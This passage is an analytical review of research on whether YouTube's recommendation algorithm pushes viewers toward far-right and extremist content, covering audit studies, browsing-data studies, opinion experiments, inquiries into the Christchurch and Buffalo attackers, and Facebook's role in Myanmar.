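The far-right account was twice as likely to receive extreme videos and 1.39 times as likely to receive fringe ones. For the other two accounts, extreme videos were about three times less likely. YouTube also placed extreme videos higher on the far-right account's homepage, at a median position of 5, compared with 10 for moderate videos. All three accounts had the same subscriptions, so the difference must have come from what they watched or from chance.

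The experiment used only one account for each kind of viewing, so the results could be due to chance. It also started with an existing interest in the far right, so it provides little evidence about how somebody might acquire one. But it shows that YouTube responded to far-right viewing by offering more extreme material, which an anonymous crawl could not have detected.

Whittaker and colleagues ran almost the same experiment on Reddit and found no significant increase in extreme posts for the far-right account. But only 30 of the 2,100 Reddit posts they collected were extreme, or about ten per account, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also compared different feeds on Gab, a small social network popular with the far right, and found no promotion of extreme posts, though technical faults on the site limited them to five sessions.

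### A hundred thousand scripts

To avoid the problem of small samples, Haroon and colleagues created more than 100,000 scripted accounts. University lawyers reviewed the plan and, citing legal precedent, judged that it did not violate YouTube's terms. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 political videos, all from one of five positions ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded the account's homepage. They also had it follow YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 steps, starting from a political video.

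To place videos on a political scale, the researchers used Twitter. They found people who had tweeted a video and counted how many prominent left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A video whose sharers follow 30 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones scores (30 − 10)/40, or +0.5. Videos scoring from +0.6 to +1 counted as very right, and those scoring below −0.6 as very left.

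The homepages strongly reflected what the accounts had watched. The first suggestion was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing accounts and very left-wing for 58% of the very left-wing ones. Opposing views still appeared, especially further down the page.

Following the suggestions made the videos only slightly more extreme on this scale. The average slant rose from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right accounts and moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts. The researchers call these changes too small to matter much. However, the averages could hardly have changed much, because each covered only videos already classed as very right or very left. If YouTube replaced moderately right-wing videos with very right-wing ones, the very-right average could stay the same.

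A separate measure did show such a shift for very-right accounts, with very-right videos 37% more common at the end of the trail than at the start. There was no comparable increase in very-left videos for very-left accounts.

Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations to 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had labelled as alt-right, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. Such recommendations made up 1.2% of the total at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth. Accounts trained on very-right videos received 22,146 of them, and accounts trained on centrist videos still received 16,101.

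Over the whole trail, 36.1% of all accounts and 40% of the very-right accounts came across at least one problematic channel. As with Facebook's political groups, problematic channels made up a small share of recommendations but reached about a third of accounts.

The problematic share fell after the tenth step, though the researchers suspect that this reflects gaps in the lists they used. Those lists, compiled by earlier researchers, included 37.9% of the channels YouTube recommended at the first step, whether labelled problematic or not, but only 21.6% at the twentieth, so more of the later channels had not been assessed.

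Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the earlier study of commenters, urged caution about these results in Tech Policy Press' *New study suggests rightwing bias in YouTube recommendation algorithm*. He said the scripts lacked the histories of real users and, unlike real people, followed whatever YouTube suggested. The accounts were not signed in to Google, because Google requires phone verification. They relied on cookies, which still let YouTube personalise its suggestions.

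### Real people under a fixed rule

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, used people instead of scripts. In autumn 2020 they recruited 1,639 Americans, who logged in to their own accounts and installed a browser plug-in that recorded YouTube's recommendations. Each participant started from one of 24 randomly assigned videos. Some then chose whichever suggestion interested them most. Others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second suggestion, as a script would, but the recommendations they received were still based on their own histories.

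The researchers defined their terms more carefully than most. An echo chamber meant that recommendations differed according to a user's party or viewing history. A rabbit hole meant that the politics of the videos just watched shaped what YouTube offered next. A radicalisation pathway meant that recommendations became both narrower and more extreme over time.

A mild echo chamber appeared only among people who chose their own videos. Republicans in that group received somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants. The difference disappeared among people who followed a rule instead, which suggests that it came mainly from users' choices.

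Rabbit holes appeared in both groups. The politics of the current video strongly predicted the politics of the next suggestions, and only the last two videos had much influence. A rabbit hole in this sense can be harmless, such as a run of similar videos about tax policy.

On average there was no radicalisation pathway. Recommendations did become narrower, but they moved towards moderately conservative videos for both Democrats and Republicans. Haroon's team saw a similar tilt, with centrist accounts receiving more right-leaning suggestions than left-leaning ones. The tilt is unlikely to be an accident, since the two studies used such different methods, but its cause is unclear. YouTube may have more conservative videos to recommend, or, as *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026) mentions, conservative videos may attract more views and likes.

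Because an average can hide a few people with very different experiences, the researchers looked at each person's path individually in an earlier version of the study, in which all 527 participants followed viewing rules. According to Brookings, 14 people, or about 3%, ended up with recommendations that were both unusually narrow and further to the left or right than 95% of all recommendations in the study. That threshold is relative, so these people were not necessarily watching extremists. But if even a small fraction of them were, the number across YouTube's whole audience could be considerable.

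*Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the algorithm pushed people into echo chambers, though it described the effect as small. The later, larger study attributes echo chambers mainly to users. Because the explanation changed between versions, the effect was probably close to the limit of what the method could detect. Both versions found that most people did not move towards extreme content.

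### Similar accounts, different instructions

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, has tested YouTube several times with scripted or staged accounts and reached different conclusions. ISD's *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026) describes three of these tests.

In 2022, ISD set up accounts posing as Australian boys and young men. Most of the accounts watched right-wing videos first, while two control accounts watched only what YouTube recommended. YouTube's recommendations led all the accounts to the manosphere, a set of online communities hostile to feminism, and to "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it. In 2024, accounts posing as teenagers watched videos on particular interests for an average of 19 minutes a day over five days. YouTube recommended misogynistic videos, sexualised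 gaming videos, and material about self-harm and suicide to them.

ISD's 2026 test, by contrast, found no significant amount of extremist or otherwise harmful content. Three accounts posed as American men aged 29 or 30 and watched at least 150 videos each, about cryptocurrency, the game Minecraft or male stand-up comedians. Software then recorded their homepages every 15 minutes for two weeks, collecting more than 24,000 videos in all. Roughly half to two thirds of each account's recommendations matched its interest. News and politics made up 3% to 8% and came from both left and right.

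YouTube may have improved between these tests, but the accounts also behaved differently. The 2026 accounts subscribed to no channels, showed no interest in politics and watched nothing while the software was recording. The test gives a reasonable picture of what YouTube first offers a man who likes Minecraft, but the accounts never clicked on a suggestion, so it can't show whether clicking on something political would lead him to more extreme videos. ISD might also have missed a few extreme videos, since it grouped the videos by topic, checked 20 from each group and left out groups without a clear theme.

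### Why the results diverge

Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, assessed 23 studies of YouTube and problematic content. Fourteen implicated the recommendation system, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it. The case is weaker than this tally suggests, because the studies tested different versions of YouTube with different kinds of viewer and differed in what they counted.

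Timing explains some of the disagreement. Whittaker's team collected its data in January and February 2019, just as YouTube was introducing its filter on borderline videos. Because the filter exempted a channel's subscribers, it would have had little effect on test accounts that subscribed to ten far-right channels. Ribeiro's crawl came a few months later, after recommendations of a related set of channels had fallen sharply. None of these teams tested a personalised account before 2019, so they can't settle whether YouTube led people to the alt-right in the years when its audience was growing fastest.

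Testing without a login matters less than McCann implies, at least for the suggestions beside a video. If only the last two videos have much influence on these suggestions, as Brown and colleagues found, an anonymous visitor may see roughly what a regular user sees. Logging in matters more on the homepage, where YouTube has no current video to work from and relies more on the viewer's history. Whittaker's team found its effect on the homepage, and Haroon's team found that recommendations there matched an account's politics most closely.

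The number of recommendations followed also affects the result. Ledwich and Zaitsev looked only one recommendation ahead, but in Haroon's test the share of problematic channels doubled between the first recommendation and the tenth. Keijzer, Erhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Rabbit Holes*, mapped 154,311 recommendation links between videos on 40 topics and found that the networks of conspiracy videos were small and had few links. Someone who follows suggestions at random from such a video would probably soon leave the topic.

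Labels cause the most confusion, because researchers put the same channels into different categories.

| Channel | Ribeiro and colleagues | Ledwich and Zaitsev |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Rogan | Intellectual Dark Web | Critic of social justice activism |
| Sargon of Akkad | Alt-lite | Critic of social justice activism |
| Ben Shapiro | Intellectual Dark Web | Religious conservative |
| Stefan Molyneux | Alt-lite | White identitarian |

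Ribeiro's team classes both Sargon of Akkad and Molyneux as alt-lite, so it counts a recommendation from Joe Rogan to either one as a step towards the extreme. Ledwich and Zaitsev put Sargon in the same category as Rogan and Molyneux under white identity politics, so they count only the recommendation of Molyneux as a move to a different category.

Haroon and colleagues combined both sets of labels and treated all the categories in the table as problematic, along with socialist channels. Their 2.5% therefore includes much that few people would call extremist, and the share of violent or white supremacist material must have been smaller. Channel labels also miss some conspiracy videos. Fox News was among the channels behind the later rebound in conspiracy recommendations that Faddoul and colleagues recorded, but Ledwich and Zaitsev would count all its videos as mainstream.

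A left-right scale doesn't measure whether a video is false or hateful. In Haroon's test, the average slant barely moved while the share of problematic channels doubled. Brown's team measured only political slant, so it could have missed a similar increase.

Finally, a script that accepts every suggestion is unlike any real viewer, and whether it overstates or understates exposure to conspiracy theories depends on whom it is meant to represent. It overstates exposure for someone who dislikes such videos and will skip the few that appear, but understates it for someone who will pick them out every time and then be offered more. Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, tried to make scripts more lifelike by having them choose videos according to assigned emotional preferences. Other researchers have had scripts replay real people's viewing histories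 and then follow fixed rules, so that each script could be compared with the person it copied. On average, the scripts played less partisan material than the people watched, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*.

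## Studies of real YouTube viewers

A script that accepts every suggestion shows where YouTube's recommendations lead, but not how many people follow them. Several research teams have therefore recorded what volunteers watched in their own time, and one has tested whether different recommendations change people's opinions. The recordings showed that extremist channels had a small audience and that most of the viewing came from people who already subscribed to such channels. The evidence only partly supports the conclusion that recommendations matter little.

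### Four years of browsing records

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) used the largest set of records. The records came from Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, which logged the web pages that a panel of Americans visited on desktop computers between January 2016 and December 2019. The panel included 309,813 YouTube users, who opened 21 million videos.

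The researchers took their labels from Ribeiro's team and from Ledwich and Zaitsev, which gave them 974 political channels in six categories. The far-right category included the alt-right, and a category they called "anti-woke" combined most of the Intellectual Dark Web with similar critics of social justice activism.

The researchers grouped the viewers of these channels each month by what they watched. More than 70% of viewers got at least 80% of their political videos from a single category, and most viewers stayed in the same group from one month to the next. The far-right group made up about 0.05% of users and shrank slightly after the end of 2016, but its members watched more, and far-right videos rose from 0.17% of all viewing time in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019.

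Anti-woke channels grew much faster, from 0.31% of viewing time to 1.02%. Only about 2% of anti-woke viewers moved to the far-right group by the following month, while 6% of far-right viewers moved the other way. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that the data did not support some critics' suspicion that anti-woke channels were a gateway to the far right. That conclusion may be premature, because 2% is a monthly rate. If every anti-woke viewer had an independent 2% chance each month, about a fifth would pass through the far-right group within a year. The true figure is probably well below that, since the same people may have gone back and forth, but it could still be large enough to matter.

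Nielsen's records don't include the recommendations people saw, so the researchers looked for three signs that recommendations were driving far-right viewing.

People's viewing on YouTube was closely related to their reading elsewhere. Members of the right and far-right groups were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to read far-right material on other sites. If YouTube were pushing people to the right, their viewing there should be more extreme than their reading elsewhere. The close relationship is weak evidence against such an effect, because someone who discovers far-right material on YouTube may well go on to read it on other sites, such as Breitbart.

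The researchers also checked which page people had visited just before each video.

| Page visited just before the video | Left | Anti-woke | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 40.1% | 38.6% | 35.8% |
| YouTube homepage | 10.7% | 12.0% | 7.9% |
| Search | 10.5% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| YouTube channel page | 2.7% | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| Another website | 33.7% | 35.5% | 41.3% |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues count the homepage as an alternative to recommendations, although YouTube fills it with them. If homepage views are added to the first row, about 44% of far-right views, a large share, could have come from a recommendation. The same calculation gives 51% for left-wing channels, a category that consists largely of mainstream media, and 41% for centrist channels. This suggests that far-right channels did not depend unusually heavily on YouTube's suggestions. Facebook's 64% figure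 came without such a comparison. The YouTube figures are approximate because a viewer with several tabs open may have reached a video from a different page than the one recorded.

The last sign would be far-right videos becoming more common as a session went on, since a longer session gives YouTube more chances to recommend them. In sessions of 20 or more videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. They were also less common in long sessions than in short ones. This is evidence against viewers shifting towards far-right videos within a session, but 80% of sessions consisted of a single video, and the test would miss a change over months of short visits.

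### Who watched extremist channels in 2020

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded recommendations as well as viewing, which filled the main gap in the Nielsen data. Participants installed a browser extension that logged the pages they visited and saved a copy of each YouTube video page, including the suggestions beside the video. The extension ran from late July to December 2020, for a median of 133 days per person.

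An ordinary sample would contain very few people who watch extremists, so the researchers started with three groups totalling 4,000 people from the polling company YouGov. Two thousand were a nationally representative sample, 1,000 had expressed high racial or gender resentment in a 2018 survey, and 1,000 were heavy YouTube users.

Weighting corrects for the extra people in the last two groups. Suppose resentful people are 10% of the population but 25% of a sample. Each of them counts as 0.4 of a person and everyone else as 1.2, which restores the proportions of the population.

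Weighting can't correct for every difference between people who agree to take part and people who refuse. In the representative group, 39% installed the extension, compared with 10% of the resentful group, which supplied 97 of the 1,181 participants. Even after weighting, 20% of those who installed it were Republicans, against 31% of the 4,000. People who refuse to let academics track their browsing may well watch more extremist videos than people who agree, so the audience could be larger than the study found. Yesilada and Lewandowsky describe an earlier browser study in which 9.2% of participants saw a video from an extremist channel.

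In the 2020 data, 6% of participants watched at least one extremist channel. The extremist list contained 290 channels, including those of Stefan Molyneux and the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke. The researchers also listed 322 "alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's, and 15% of participants watched at least one of those. Only 0.6% of participants, or about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

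Subscribers to the channel that posted the video accounted for 55% of views of extremist videos, and people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85%. Nearly half of the views followed a visit to a page outside YouTube, and 9.3% followed a visit to a fringe social network such as Gab.

Resentment measured in 2018, particularly hostile sexism, predicted who would watch extremist channels in 2020. The survey measured hostile sexism by asking whether people agreed with claims such as that women who lose fairly to men typically complain of discrimination. The statistical model predicted that an otherwise typical person with the lowest sexism score would watch extremist channels for about five seconds a week, and one with the highest score for 51 minutes. Racial resentment made no clear difference once the model included sexism, but people who scored high on one usually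 scored high on the other, so their effects are hard to separate.

Chen and colleagues then counted how often a recommendation had led a viewer to more extreme content. They defined a rabbit hole by four conditions, and each row of the table adds one condition to those in the rows above.

| Condition | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 7.3% |
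| Moved to a more extreme type of channel by doing so | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to the recommended channel | 4.7% |
| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% |

Only 1.0% of participants met all four conditions and ended up at an extremist channel, but they were about one in six of the 6% who watched such a channel at all. At some point in those months, YouTube recommended an extremist channel to these viewers, although they subscribed to none. Most such encounters were brief. Viewers who subscribed to no extremist channel spent an average of two or three seconds a week on extremist videos, compared with 15 minutes for subscribers.

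Recommendations mattered much more for people already watching extremist channels. Beside videos from those channels, 41% of YouTube's suggestions were for other extremist videos. YouTube very rarely suggested extremist videos beside mainstream news or non-political videos.

### Replaying a real viewer's history

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) estimated what people would have watched if they had left the choice to YouTube, which their clicks alone don't show. They did this by giving automated accounts the viewing histories of real people.

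They took 125 sequences of 120 videos from Nielsen records for October 2021 to December 2022. Far-right viewers supplied 93 of these sequences and centrists the other 32. For each sequence, four logged-in accounts watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three stopped copying the person and followed a rule, which was to play the first suggestion beside the video, a random suggestion beside it or a random video from the homepage. The researchers scored every video by the politics of its channel and calculated:

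preference = average partisanship of the person's own videos − average partisanship of the rule-follower's videos

On the study's scale, scores above +0.16 counted as far right. If a person's own videos averaged +0.20 and the rule-follower's averaged +0.09, the preference would be +0.11, meaning that the person chose more partisan videos than they would have seen by following YouTube's suggestions alone. If the rule-follower's videos averaged +0.25 instead, the preference would be −0.05, meaning that YouTube's suggestions alone would have led to more partisan videos than the person chose.

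The gap was positive under all three rules. It was largest for people who watched the most far-right material and small for centrists. Thirty extra far-right videos among the first 60 widened it by about 0.06 to 0.09, roughly the distance from one political category to the next. Ribeiro, a co-author who had earlier studied commenters moving to the alt-right, said that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they usually do, as Brown reported in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024).

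In the earlier browsing study, people who watched four far-right videos in one session went on to watch about half a minute more of such material per day than similar people who had not. A growing interest in the subject is a likelier explanation than YouTube responding to the burst by recommending more. When the automated accounts copied a burst and then followed recommendations, the videos they watched were less partisan than those the real person went on to watch.

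In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to watching what a centrist watched. Far-right suggestions beside the video disappeared after about 30 centrist videos, whether the account had watched 30 far-right videos or 120. On the homepage, a few remained after 90 centrist videos.

The comparison does not show what people would watch on a YouTube without recommendations. The viewer in the earlier example always sees ten suggestions, one of them extreme, and always picks that one. A rule-follower picking at random would get 10% extreme videos, so the method would count the remaining 90 percentage points as the viewer's preference. But without recommendations, extreme videos might have made up only 40% of what this viewer watched. The recommendations would then have more than doubled the viewer's extreme viewing, even though they were on average far milder than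 what the viewer watched.

The experiment shows that, on average, YouTube was not steering these viewers further right than their own choices took them. It can't establish where their tastes came from, because the replayed histories began in late 2021 and earlier recommendations may have helped form those tastes.

### Changing the recommendations and measuring opinions

Even a large change in what people watch might not change their beliefs. To test this, Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and controlled its recommendations (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage.

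In the first three experiments, participants took a survey and returned a week later to watch real YouTube videos. After each video they chose the next from four suggestions, up to five videos in total. The researchers randomly gave some people a slanted system, in which three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video just watched, and gave the others an even split. People spent an average of 23 minutes on the site and then answered the survey's policy questions again. The researchers combined these answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

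The slanted system changed what people watched but hardly moved their opinions. It raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points, and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. The researchers found an effect on opinions in only two groups, both in the third experiment. Conservatives became 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative. The experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question.

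In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose what to watch. Some saw a sequence of videos that became steadily more extreme, while others saw one that stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference. Moderates did respond to whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the method could detect persuasion when it happened.

These are the best experiments on recommendations and opinion on YouTube, but the treatment was mild. The two systems differed by one suggestion in four, and participants used them for less than half an hour. Liu and colleagues also describe a longer experiment by Haroon's group with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges towards balanced news changed what they watched but again had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

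The choice of topic is a bigger limitation. Liu and colleagues avoided subjects such as white nationalism because showing people videos about them would raise serious ethical problems. Someone who comes to oppose a higher minimum wage has not been radicalised in any useful sense, so the experiments measure a possible step towards polarisation and do not show how people respond to extremist videos.

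### People whose views became more extreme

Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, used a measure closer to radicalisation. In August 2021 and again a year later, they asked 1,100 Americans whether they would support a group that broke the law or used violence for their side of an issue, such as abortion or immigration. YouGov tracked what the participants watched on YouTube between the two surveys.

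Each person answered about two of five issues, on a seven-point scale. The researchers took whichever answer had moved further towards extremism and labelled a person "more extreme" if that change was more than one standard deviation above the average. That left 52 such people with enough recorded viewing to study, and 286 whose views had stayed roughly the same.

The language in the videos that the 52 watched scored 7% higher for anger and 13% higher for grievance. Videos from their favourite channels scored 40% higher for anger than videos from other channels. However, 70% of the favourite channels, including CNN, Fox and MSNBC, covered news and politics, compared with 34% of the others, many of which made entertainment. Much of the difference may therefore come from comparing news with entertainment.

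The rule also labelled people "more extreme" if their change was more than one standard deviation above the average. About 16% of any bell-shaped distribution lies above that line, so the rule would have picked out a similar share to the 14% it found even if all the changes were random noise in survey answers. Choosing the larger of two changes makes the problem worse. The average of the larger changes was 0.47 points, while average shifts on single issues were only about 0.06 to 0.13.

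Among the 52, exposure to angry language fell by roughly 30% over the year, while it rose among people whose views stayed the same. This timing also doesn't fit the simple explanation that angry videos make people extreme. Earlier viewing may still have had a delayed effect, or people with grievances may seek out angry videos.

Chandio and Nithyanand also asked whether channels lead their audiences or follow them. They used a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of another. Angrier videos from the favourite channels predicted that the 52 viewers would watch angrier videos up to three days later, and angrier viewing also predicted angrier videos from the channels. The researchers interpret this as a feedback loop but acknowledge that the test can't establish causes. CNN was certainly not responding to these 52 viewers, and a war or a court ruling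 would make both series angrier at slightly different times.

The study has no data on recommendations, but it points to an effect that the other studies would miss. If a ranking system rewards angry videos, channels may learn to make more of them, and the videos on offer then become angrier for everyone, including people who never click on a suggestion. Replaying viewers' histories can't detect this, because the real viewer and the rule-follower both choose from the same supply of videos.

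### Missing years and rare cases

Most of these studies began after January 2019, when YouTube started demoting borderline videos. Chen and colleagues say their data can't show what the system recommended before then, and the replayed histories have the same limit. YouTube may have stopped a serious problem shortly before researchers could measure it.

The objection does not apply to the first browsing study, because three of its four years came before the change and the far-right group didn't grow after 2016. But nobody recorded the recommendations, so the evidence from the most important years is indirect. Liu and colleagues partly got round this problem by making their slanted system more one-sided than the current YouTube, although they couldn't know how closely their system resembled the old YouTube.

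Subscriptions can also hide the influence of earlier recommendations. Suppose someone followed a single recommendation to an extremist channel in 2017, subscribed and watched 200 of its videos in 2020. Chen's data would show 200 views by a subscriber, but not the recommendation that led to them. Similarly, the 2018 survey came too late to show whether YouTube had already increased viewers' resentment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and add that people who were easily led may have subscribed before the study began, leaving fewer new cases to find.

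Samples of this size also can't reliably detect rare events. If recommendations radicalise one person in 10,000, there is about an 89% chance that a sample of 1,181 contains no cases. Even if researchers had examined every participant and found no cases, they could only have ruled out rates above roughly 1 in 400. Paul puts the number of regular American users at about 247 million in *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, so a rate of one in 10,000 would mean nearly 25,000 people.

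A larger sample doesn't help much if the study measures averages. If one participant in 10,000 moved from one end of Liu's opinion scale to the other, the average would change by 0.0001, at least 200 times less than the experiments could reliably detect. At that rate, the Nielsen panel would include about 31 such people, but their browsing records wouldn't identify them. Interviews with extremists do study people who changed, but they have no comparison group.

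The rate of one in 10,000 is only an illustration, and no study has estimated the real rate. The fact that a survey could have missed an effect is not evidence that the effect exists.

These objections leave the case against a large general effect mostly intact. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century", and that it led viewers to ever more extreme videos on almost any subject. If this had been happening to a substantial share of ordinary viewers, the far-right audience should have grown between 2016 and 2018, and far-right videos should have become more common late in long sessions, but neither happened. In 2020, people who subscribed to no extremist channels spent little time watching them. In Liu's experiments, more one-sided suggestions did not quickly change most people's opinions, at least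 on ordinary political questions.

### Hosting and subscriptions

A small audience of committed viewers is still a problem, even if recommendations did not create it. In Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube*, Brendan Nyhan, one of Chen's co-authors, objects that YouTube is still hosting extremist content "for free and funneling it to subscribers". Creators can earn a share of the advertising revenue from their videos, or use the videos to sell merchandise and ask for donations.

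YouTube designed its filter on borderline videos to exempt recommendations to a channel's own subscribers, who accounted for 55% of the extremist-channel views in Chen's data. Many of the other views began with a link from another site, which the filter doesn't affect either. To affect most of this viewing, YouTube would have to remove the channels or stop promoting their new videos to subscribers.

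## Attackers, recruits and the lawsuits over recommendations

Studies of ordinary viewers can easily miss rare cases of radicalisation. Investigators and sociologists have therefore also studied people who committed murder or joined a neo-Nazi group, and tried to establish how they were radicalised. Victims' families have sued platform companies over their recommendations. The companies have mostly won, but none of those wins rested on a finding that recommendations were harmless.

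### What two attackers used

On 15 March 2019 Brenton Tarrant murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, after publishing a document called "The Great Replacement". The Royal Commission of Inquiry into the attack, which reported in 2020, questioned him about his time online. Vice reported that the commissioners had no doubt he visited right-wing forums, subscribed to right-wing YouTube channels and read a great deal about immigration and far-right theory. Tarrant told them that he did not often comment on extreme right-wing sites and that YouTube was "a far more significant source of information and inspiration".

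The commissioners found evidence of substantial YouTube use, which they considered consistent with his claim, according to passages quoted in *Christchurch commission Myopia about far right terror YouTube radicalization led to massacre* (2020), a post on the partisan left-wing site Daily Kos. He had also given money to Stefan Molyneux, one of the YouTubers researchers had struggled to classify.

None of this establishes what YouTube recommended to him. A subscriber may have found a channel through a recommendation, a search or a link on a forum. The commissioners described one theory that YouTube's recommendations drove viewers to ever more extreme videos and another that far-right videos were plentiful because people wanted them, but did not choose between them.

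Tarrant's ranking of his influences is also open to doubt. The commissioners thought he had probably posted on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, but they had no direct evidence. In 2024 researchers at the University of Auckland, including Chris Wilson, identified 4chan posts that they attribute to him, some of which discussed attacks about a year before his own. Rogers (2026), in *Are Royal Commissions of Inquiry fit for purpose?*, describes an embarrassingly large gap between what Wilson and Michal Dziwulski discovered for a later book and what the commissioners disclosed. In UTS's *Looking for radical connections*, a digital media researcher had already expressed surprise at how little attention the commissioners paid to Tarrant's online activities.

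The Buffalo inquiry had better records. On 14 May 2022 Payton Gendron killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Letitia James, the state's attorney general, subpoenaed and obtained thousands of pages of documents. She concluded that racist and violent content on "4chan, Reddit, and elsewhere" had radicalised him, according to Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022). Gendron wrote that he started browsing 4chan in May 2020 because he was bored. Good Morning America reported that he watched a clip of the Christchurch attack there. According to BuzzFeed News, he later used 4chan, Reddit and the chat service Discord to plan his own attack, and broadcast it on the livestreaming site Twitch.

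4chan has no personalised recommendations, so everyone who opens one of its boards sees the same threads, normally sorted by most recent reply. Reddit does recommend posts, but its users also choose forums to join. James's findings are therefore strong evidence that Gendron was radicalised online, but weak evidence that a recommendation system did it. Other sites may well have recommended racist content to him, but 4chan, the main site she named, could have radicalised him without such recommendations.

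### Red pill stories

Activists who have not committed an attack can describe at greater length how they came to their views. In *Red pill stories*, Karas (2025) studied members of Patriotic Alternative, one of Britain's largest fascist organisations. Mark Collett, a former publicity director of the British National Party, founded it in 2019 and promoted it on YouTube, where he had more than 100,000 subscribers before the site banned him. A "red pill" story, named after a scene in *The Matrix*, is an account of how someone came to see what they now regard as the truth.

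Karas's accepted manuscript analyses accounts that 34 activists had already given in video interviews, podcasts and blog posts. In a press release from Karas's university, Lacroix gives the number of activists as 40. Lacroix reports that 33 of the 40 called social media an important part of their conversion and 27 cited YouTube, many of them pointing to its algorithm. The 27 may not all have meant recommendations, since people also use YouTube to search for videos or follow a favourite speaker.

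If several people independently describe moving from mild videos to fascist ones through YouTube's suggestions, it is hard to deny that this sometimes happens. Karas also cites an investigation of leaked chat messages from 75 fascist activists by Bellingcat, a group that works with publicly available evidence. Of these activists, 39 credited the internet with their conversion, and YouTube was the website they discussed most. They mentioned particular creators more often than individual videos, and seemed to have watched a lot of each creator's work. That fits the viewing records from 2020, in which subscribers accounted for most of the time spent on extremist channels.

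Karas's sample includes only people who joined, not those who watched the same videos and lost interest, so the accounts can't show how common the route is.

They also cannot show what would have happened without YouTube. Several of the group's organisers came from the British National Party and had been on the far right since before social media, so there were other routes into the movement. YouTube is also so widely used that any group of young Britons would probably mention it when explaining their interests. A comparison with people who joined a mainstream party would help to show whether fascists relied on YouTube unusually heavily.

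Activists also had reasons to shape the stories they told in public. Karas describes the far right's media production as part of a deliberate strategy to spread its ideas. A story about an ordinary person who gradually discovered the truth by watching videos makes better propaganda than one about loneliness or a friend who recruited him. Karas also discusses Lee and Knott's study of 354 introductory posts on the web forum Fascist Forge, which found that newcomers learned from each other how to tell such stories. Lee and Knott warned that some of the stories might be entirely made up.

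Former members of the movement are not necessarily more reliable. Karas notes that guilt and fading memories can distort their accounts, and those who regret joining might find it comforting to blame an algorithm. Active fascists don't need that excuse, so it is more telling that they also credit YouTube.

In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026), Karas calls the role of YouTube's algorithm in these activists' journeys "undeniable". That seems fair if he means that many of them followed its suggestions along the way, but it goes too far if he means that they would not have become neo-Nazis without it.

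### Facebook and the Rohingya

The case with the most victims is in Myanmar, where the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson in August 2017 that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's systems had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya, that the company had ignored years of warnings, and that it owed the survivors compensation.

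Amnesty's best illustration of the mechanism is a local campaign to reduce hatred that Facebook supported in 2014. Facebook provided stickers with peaceful messages, which people could post in reply to hateful content. The ranking system treated the stickers as a sign that users were enjoying the posts, and showed the posts to more people.

Amnesty also cites an internal document about a video of Ashin Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim preaching. More than 70% of the video's views came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had just watched something else. This is direct evidence that Facebook recommended the video, but it dates from after the 2017 attacks and concerns only one video. Like the 64% figure for German extremist groups, the 70% figure needs to be compared with a baseline, here the share for ordinary videos.

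It is harder to establish how much the promotion of hatred added to the violence. The persecution of the Rohingya began long before Facebook existed, soldiers carried out much of the killing under orders, and the army ran its own propaganda accounts. In 2018, UN investigators called Facebook a useful instrument for spreading hate. They also called for an independent examination of how far posts on Facebook had led to real violence, and regretted that the company could not give them data on hate speech in Myanmar.

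A report that Facebook commissioned concluded that the company had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. Facebook accepted this conclusion in 2018. Responding to Amnesty in 2022, Meta said it supported efforts to hold the army accountable, had given information to UN investigators and was taking advice from local organisations on its safety work in Myanmar.

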